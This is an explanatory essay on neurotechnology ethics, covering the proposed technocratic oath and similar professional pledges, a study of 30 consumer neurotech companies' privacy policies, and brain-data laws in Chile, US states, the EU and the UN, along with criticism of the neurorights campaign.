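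### Would a medical model work for engineers?

In most countries, doctors need a degree and a licence to practise, so there is a natural moment to ask every new doctor to swear an oath. People enter neurotechnology from electrical engineering, neuroscience, machine learning and business, and they do not need a licence. Uribe-Etxebarria told Telos in the same interview that Sherpa.ai often does not require a degree, only certain skills, so an oath at graduation would miss some of the people his company hires.

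*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) gives a further reason to doubt that medicine's success would transfer. Medicine's long shared history and fairly narrow aims helped it develop common standards, while AI developers come from many disciplines with different cultures, incentives and obligations. The paper credits medicine's ethical tradition with a strong influence on how doctors behave, but that tradition became part of teaching and training over a long time, which a single ceremony could hardly reproduce. The objection is somewhat weaker for neurotechnology than for AI in general, because neurotechnology is a smaller field with more ties to medicine. It is weakest for implants, whose makers already work closely with surgeons.

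Many engineers in Canada have taken an oath of their own for about a century, in the Ritual of the Calling of an Engineer. *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010) reproduces the text, in which engineers promise "upon my honor and Cold Iron" not to let bad workmanship or faulty material pass. So engineers can sustain such a tradition, though in Canada they also have licensing bodies. The promise is mostly about the quality of the work, so a well-built device for spying on people's moods would not obviously break it.

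Álamos and colleagues can reply to much of this that they offer the oath as only "one approach". Yuste made the same point in 2023, when he put the oath last in a list of measures, after human rights guidelines, technical protections such as encryption, and the treatment of all brain data as sensitive health data. The Neurorights Foundation likewise wants companies, scientists and investors to help write an ethical code for self-governance while governments pass new laws.

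The reply answers the complaint that an oath cannot protect people on its own, since nobody in the group says it can, but it leaves open how much the oath would add. The oath would most plausibly help in cases the law does not yet cover, where a developer who has already thought about privacy may notice a problem that others miss. But a company could also point to its oath when legislators ask whether the industry needs stricter rules. *Ethics and Governance of Neurotechnology in Africa* quotes critics who say that big technology companies' ethical commitments often serve to protect their public image.

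### Uptake, and other pledges

No company, university or professional society appears to have publicly adopted the technocratic oath as of December 2026, more than six years after Columbia announced the draft. The Neurorights Foundation's *Publications* lists the oath among the group's articles and mentions no signatories.

Others in the field have shown modest interest in professional codes. *Ethical Governance Strategies for the Responsible Innovation of Neurotechnologies*, a literature review, cites three articles that recommend them. It also cites three that recommend giving developers support or incentives to act responsibly, an approach that deals more directly with the pressure to make a profit.

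The Biomedical Engineer's Pledge is the closest comparison. A group at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona led the international team that wrote it, and announced it in the university's *New initiative* (2023). It has ten promises, the first of which combines doing good with avoiding harm. Its text is free online, and the university's *Biomedical Engineer's Pledge* lists supporters at universities in countries including Spain, Israel, India, China, Britain and the United States. IFMBE, the international federation for medical and biological engineering, announced that the university's biomedical engineering graduates would read the pledge for the first time. Unlike the pledge, the technocratic oath has no text that people can read and no occasion for reading it. It is unknown whether the pledge has changed anyone's work.

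In 2016, the cybersecurity volunteers of I Am The Cavalry published a Hippocratic Oath with five principles for connected medical devices, such as pacemakers that exchange data over a network. Woods, Coravos and Corman (2019) reported in *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* that the oath had broad support and had influenced regulation. Woods and Corman were part of the organisation, so they were partly judging their own work. If their account is right, an oath can matter even when few people swear it, because regulators can adopt its principles.

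Oaths for AI and software developers have multiplied, but none has become standard. In 2018 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni adapted Lasagna's medical oath for AI in response to a suggestion by two Microsoft executives. NetOne's *The digital oath* (2024) presents a pledge, in preparation since 2019, for people involved in any stage of a digital system's life. The Oxford Oath is for AI engineers and business leaders. According to the Fundación Pablo VI, the network behind it gives priority to people who bring a religious perspective. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Oath and open letter text* was still a public draft in April 2026, and there was no way yet to swear it formally.

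An AI academy in Barcelona has gone further by asking all its students to sign a pledge. They promise to respect other people's privacy as if it were their own and to "disobey unjust requests", as quoted in The Sociable's *AI academy asks students to sign ethical contract akin to Hippocratic Oath*. The seven principles of the technocratic oath include no equally direct guidance on unjust requests from an employer.

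### An engineer asked to sell moods

Suppose an engineer who has sworn the technocratic oath works for a company that makes EEG headbands for meditation. Her manager asks her to build a feature that estimates wearers' moods and passes the results to advertisers, who will pay extra to reach people who feel low.

Most of the principles count against the feature. It does not benefit wearers and could harm them, for instance if a gambling company bought access to people at their worst moments. It also turns wearers' feelings into a product, which is close to what Yuste means by treating people as objects.

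The manager might answer that wearers will have to read a plain explanation before opting in, and that the income will pay for free headbands for people who cannot afford them. The plan would then satisfy autonomy and transparency, at least formally, and may even promote justice. Privacy and dignity still count against it, but the list of principles does not give them priority. Two engineers could therefore swear the oath in good faith and reach opposite decisions. A rule against selling inferred moods, even with the wearer's consent, would settle the question.

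If she refuses anyway, the manager can give the work to a colleague who never took the oath. She may lose a promotion or her job, and the oath gives her no legal protection and no board to hear her complaint. A surgeon who refuses an improper operation is in a stronger position, because the hospital can replace her only with another licensed surgeon, who would also risk losing a licence. Changing jobs might not help the engineer much. Yuste told Rodrigues that his foundation had studied the contracts of 30 neurotechnology companies and that all of them had customers sign over rights to their brain data to third parties.

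Her position would be stronger if the company had also taken the oath publicly, because she could tell the manager that the feature breaks the company's own promise. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise about privacy as a deceptive practice. A company's oath could therefore have some legal force that an engineer's personal oath would not, which also gives companies a reason not to take the oath.

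The manager will probably call the project "personalisation" rather than selling people's moods, and the truth-telling experiment suggests that an oath works less well when nobody describes the act plainly. She would therefore have the best chance at the first design meeting, where she could describe the feature in plain words and propose that the headband calculate the mood score itself and show it only to the wearer.

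## Why Yuste also wants binding law

An engineer who refuses to help sell people's moods needs more than an oath to support her, and Yuste has never proposed relying on an oath alone. In their 2017 comment, Yuste and colleagues called for new international law before proposing a code of conduct modelled on medicine. They wanted governments to add clauses protecting identity and agency to human rights treaties. They doubted that this would be enough, so they also proposed a convention listing prohibited uses of neurotechnology, modelled on the convention against enforced disappearance. A United Nations working group would check whether signatory countries were complying and recommend sanctions when needed. Yuste and colleagues also wanted strict regulation of military uses, with a UN-led commission behind any moratorium. But they were wary of banning particular technologies outright, because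 that could push the work underground.

### A treaty, or the rules of medicine

In 2023 Yuste proposed that regulators classify all data from the brain as sensitive health data and apply existing medical rules to them, which would not require a treaty. The following year he told Rodrigues that regulators should also inspect the devices. He published a book on neurorights in 2025. In August 2026 he was still calling for a legal framework in *Cómo blindar la mente en la era de la neurotecnología*, a La Prensa interview marked as sponsored content.

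Yuste told a committee of the Spanish Senate in December 2024 that the best solution would be an international treaty and an international agency, because rules in one country achieve little if its neighbour has none (Senado, 2024). He admitted that this would be extremely difficult, so he also works at every level below the international one, down to individual states and provinces.

Yuste's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which he said had controlled atomic energy without a single failure. That overstates its record, because India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested nuclear weapons since the agency opened in 1957. Neurotechnology would also be harder to control than uranium, which is scarce and detectable, because a small workshop can build an EEG headset from cheap parts.

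When a senator asked how Spain could help with self-regulation or regulation of the companies, Yuste talked only about laws. He mentioned the Hippocratic Oath, but only in arguing that neurotechnology should be brought under medicine, where statutes already protect patients. He did not mention the technocratic oath. He treats that oath as a minor complement to law, not a substitute or a first step, since he called for a professional code and a treaty at the same time in 2017 and has pursued both since.

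Yuste calls the second route the "medical model". Genser, Damianos and Yuste (2024), in *Safeguarding Brain Data*, describe how companies avoid medical regulation by promising wellness instead of health, much as sellers of dietary supplements do. The medical model would prevent this by classifying every device as medical.

In the United States, however, reclassifying the device would not necessarily protect the data, because the health privacy law HIPAA covers only certain organisations and a headset company could still fall outside it. In another answer to the senators, Yuste said that laws should protect rights because individual technologies are too hard to regulate, which is difficult to reconcile with a medical model that regulates the technologies.

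### What 30 companies told their customers

Yuste's case against leaving protection to companies rests largely on *Safeguarding Brain Data*, which the Neurorights Foundation published in April 2024. The research team searched the internet for products that collected neural data and that the public could buy or pre-order. They excluded medical devices, products sold only to businesses, and devices that stimulate the brain without recording from it, which left 30 companies.

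From August 2023 the team contacted each company up to three times to ask for the documents its customers had to accept. Two researchers separately coded each document on questions such as whether customers could delete their data, and consulted a third when they disagreed. They then compared the results with six data protection standards, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's consumer privacy law.

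| What the documents contained | Companies out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A public privacy policy that covers the device | 22 |
| Any explicit mention of neural data | 13 |
| Sharing personal data with third parties | 20 may share, 1 says it cannot, 9 unclear |
| Selling data | 2 imply that they sell, 4 say they do not, 24 silent |
| A right to withdraw consent | 16 |
| A right to delete data | 14 |
| Any mention of encryption | 6 |
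| A promise to tell customers about a security breach | 5 |
| Efforts to collect less data | 4 |

These figures give a rough idea of how far companies had voluntarily adopted the 2021 recommendations within three years. Recommendation 4 included encryption and having devices send only the minimum data, but few companies promised either. Some may encrypt data without saying so, but then customers cannot hold them to it.

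Yuste has overstated the review's results. Its headline figure, that 29 of the 30 companies can share data, counts the nine unclear policies as permitting it. He told the Spanish senators that 29 companies authorise themselves to *sell* brain data, and he told Colado, in *Nos hallamos al comienzo de una revolución darwiniana de la neurociencia*, that most of them do sell it. The review found only two companies whose policies even implied selling data. He also described all 30 as American or Canadian, although the list includes an Indian company.

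Treating silence as permission makes some sense where no law forbids a sale, but less in the European Union, where a company needs a legal basis to pass on personal data.

The review has other limits. Genser and colleagues read documents but did not observe what companies did with the data, and they say they make no claims about anyone's intentions. Only 11 companies replied. CFG, a European think tank, counted 153 consumer neurotechnology companies in 2024, though its count may include kinds of company the review deliberately left out. Genser and colleagues also estimate that a typical device needs only about a ten-thousandth of the data it collects, but they give no source for the estimate.

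All three authors had ties to the campaign for new laws, since Yuste and Genser co-founded the foundation and Damianos works at Genser's firm. They did name the companies and explain their method, so a sceptic could repeat the work. The review is good evidence that many companies told customers very little about their brain data, but weak evidence of a large trade in such data.

### Chile's amendment and its first test

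Chile was the first country to turn part of the campaign into binding law. Its 2021 constitutional amendment protects brain activity and the information that comes from it, so it is closer to recommendation 1 than any other law in force. Yuste told the Spanish senators that the amendment grew out of a talk he gave at a conference in the Chilean Senate.

The Chilean Senate also approved a more detailed neuroprotection bill. *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want* quotes its aims, which include fair access to enhancement and a right to "voluntarily control the functions of any devices connected to one's brain". The bill would apply the medical model by requiring Chile's public health institute to approve every device. Yuste said in December 2024 that no country had yet passed such a law, and Chile's bill does not appear to have become law since.

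The courts tested the amendment in 2023. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed it, had bought a headset from the American company Emotiv and sued over the recordings it kept. In August the Supreme Court ruled for him unanimously. It ordered Emotiv to delete his data and called for the Chilean authorities to examine the device. Yuste told the Spanish senators only that "a Chilean citizen" had sued, without mentioning that one of the amendment's main backers had brought the suit as a test case.

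The court made a foreign company give up data it wanted to keep, which no oath could have done. The amendment's contribution is less certain. Two Chilean law professors, Danielle Zaror Miralles and Pablo Contreras, told Spichak that the amendment was irrelevant to the case because existing data protection law already covered the deletion. If they are right, the case supports enforceable law but not neurorights.

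The Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul followed in 2023 with a similar constitutional amendment, which also requires companies that use neurotechnology to be transparent.

### Opt-in and opt-out in the United States

American states have mostly avoided new rights. Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, observes that most of the states that have acted simply added neural data to the sensitive data covered by an existing law. The protection therefore depends on what the older law already required. By 2025 four states had passed such laws:

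| State | In force since | What the law requires | Notable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Opt-in consent | Covers neural data only if someone uses them, or means to, for identification |
| California | January 2025 | No opt-in for adults, who can tell a company to limit its use of the data | The customer has to act first |
| Montana | October 2025 | Opt-in consent, with separate consent for passing data to third parties | Sits in a law written for genetic data |
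| Connecticut | July 2026 | Opt-in consent | Covers only the central nervous system |

Yuste told the Spanish senators that experts consider California's privacy law the strongest in the world. It is the weakest of the four laws when measured against recommendation 3, because it lets a company collect an adult's brain data until the customer objects. Colorado's law has the right default but a narrow definition, so it might not cover a headband company that uses EEG to learn how its customers feel rather than to identify them. Connecticut's definition leaves out wristbands, such as those Meta has developed, that read nerve signals in the arm.

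Recommendation 1 would prohibit some commercial uses regardless of consent, but none of the four laws forbids a sale that the customer has agreed to. The laws also don't specifically require the encryption in recommendation 4. California may go further on employment. In August 2026 the state was moving to regulate neurotechnology at work, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Would You Trust Your Boss With Data About Your Brain?* (2026).

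Three Democratic senators proposed the MIND Act in September 2025. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to study neural data and recommend how to protect them, but would not itself give users new rights. Congress does not appear to have passed it as of December 2026. The FTC can already pursue unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, but Antonopoulos points out in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that it must do so case by case and cannot directly regulate medical devices.

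In Europe, Yuste worked with Spain's data protection agency on amending the GDPR to name brain data, but they made no progress because all the member states would have to agree. However, the EU's AI Act already prohibits AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. An employer cannot avoid the ban by getting workers' written consent. The ban is closer to the strict part of recommendation 1 than anything in the four American laws, and legislators wrote it without creating a neuroright.

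### UNESCO and the Human Rights Council

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent, advises against non-medical use on children and warns against monitoring workers' productivity. It overlaps with much of the 2021 recommendations, and governments, rather than a group of academics, have endorsed it. But it is not binding, so a customer could not use it alone to make a company delete anything.

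The UN Human Rights Council has moved more slowly. In 2022 it asked its Advisory Committee to study neurotechnology. The committee recommended that UN treaty bodies write authoritative interpretations of existing treaties, called General Comments, on freedom of thought and on the mental integrity of people with disabilities. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste consider this the most important international effort because lawyers can cite General Comments in national courts. In April 2025 the Council asked the committee to draft guidelines for applying existing human rights law to neurotechnology.

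Yuste told the Spanish senators in December 2024 that he was working to bring brain activity under three UN treaties, on civil and political rights, torture, and racial discrimination. He thought the UN might act within a year or two if all went well. Two years later, none of those treaties mentions brain activity, and the convention he and his colleagues proposed in 2017 does not exist.

### Does the brain need rights of its own?

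Many of the critics share Yuste's worries about neurotechnology but think that existing rights cover it. In a detailed 2022 critique, Christoph Bublitz, a legal scholar at the University of Hamburg, argued that the proposal encourages "rights inflationism", in which each additional right makes the others count for less. He also objected that it overstates how special the brain is and reduces people to their brains. Spichak reports that he found it "lacks grounding in relevant scholarship".

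The human rights lawyer Susie Alegre objects on more practical grounds. She told Spichak that campaigners who call for new rights concede that current ones do not apply, which gives companies "a kind of a free pass". She would test existing rights in court first. Liz Throssell, a spokesperson for the UN Human Rights Office, also wanted to focus on applying existing standards, since changing them takes a long time.

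Yuste told Colado that this position is mistaken and based on ignorance. He cited his foundation's analysis, which concluded that international treaties protect the brain poorly. He also suggested to Spichak that some critics may receive money from industry, but the critics Spichak interviewed said they had received none from neurotechnology companies.

Yuste's better argument is that law should change as technology does. This supports new rules, but not necessarily new human rights. A treaty that never mentions brain data may still protect it, just as a general right to privacy written before e-mail existed can cover e-mails. To show a gap, Yuste would need to identify a harmful practice that courts had considered and found existing rights did not cover.

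The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Yuste told the Spanish senators that neurorights could be either new rights or extensions of old ones, and the General Comments he now supports would interpret existing rights.

Some of the five neurorights are harder to defend than others. Diego Borbón and Luisa Borbón argued in 2021 that a right to free will would write a disputed philosophical idea into law. They also questioned a right to equal access to enhancement before societies have decided whether to allow enhancement. Yuste has a partial answer to the objection about free will. He told Colado that the term is an imprecise everyday label for a complex brain process, and he told the senators that he wants decisions to come from a person's own brain without outside influence from neurotechnology. That definition avoids the philosophical dispute, but taken literally, it would count against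 a brain stimulator that helps a depressed patient make better decisions, even if the patient had asked for the device.

Mental privacy is the easiest of the five to defend, but its limits are unclear too. In *Neurotecnología, neuroderechos y neurosis de los derechos*, de Lora (2026) asks why neural data need special protection, and whether anyone can trace them to an individual as they can with DNA. Yuste himself made an exception before the Spanish Senate, where he suggested that anyone about to govern a country might have a brain scan, and might fail if the regions involved in aggression were too active. He admitted that he was naive about politics. But a compulsory scan would violate recommendation 1's strict right to withhold brain data, and no scan can reliably predict whether a politician will start a war.

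### Two co-authors with doubts

Joseph Fins, a physician and ethicist at Weill Cornell Medicine, signed both the 2017 comment and the 2021 recommendations. In 2022 he nevertheless warned that Chile's reform, by framing rights as protection from interference, could unintentionally hold back research and treatment for people with severe brain injuries. Some of these patients are conscious but cannot speak or move, so they cannot consent to the implant that might let them communicate. Fins wanted the law to consider both what people need to live well and what others must not do to them.

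Yuste told Rodrigues that he worries less about medical uses, because patients already have legal protection, and that he mainly wants to regulate devices people use at home. The American state laws largely match that focus, but Chile's amendment covers brain activity in general, so a hospital's lawyers might read it cautiously.

Anna Wexler, who studies consumer neurotechnology at the University of Pennsylvania, also signed both papers. In a 2019 article she criticised "neurohype" and urged ethicists to pay more attention to what devices on sale actually do. J. Carlos Lara Gálvez, who directs the Chilean digital rights group Derechos Digitales, likewise complained to Spichak about the "highly exaggerated claims" of some prominent supporters of neurorights.

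In his Senate testimony, for example, Yuste said that a team in Sydney had used an EEG cap and generative AI to decode 40 to 50% of the words that volunteers were thinking. In fact, the volunteers had been silently reading set passages, and the score measured how far the computer's words overlapped with the text. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024), Jo and colleagues found that models of this kind could score about as well on random noise as on real EEG. Decoding from implants is much more reliable, but implants are not sold to consumers online.

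Claims like this can lead legislators to write laws against mind-reading while neglecting more ordinary problems. Girardi's complaint against Emotiv, for example, was that the company had kept his recordings. Requiring companies to delete recordings on request would be worthwhile even if nobody ever learned to read thoughts from them.
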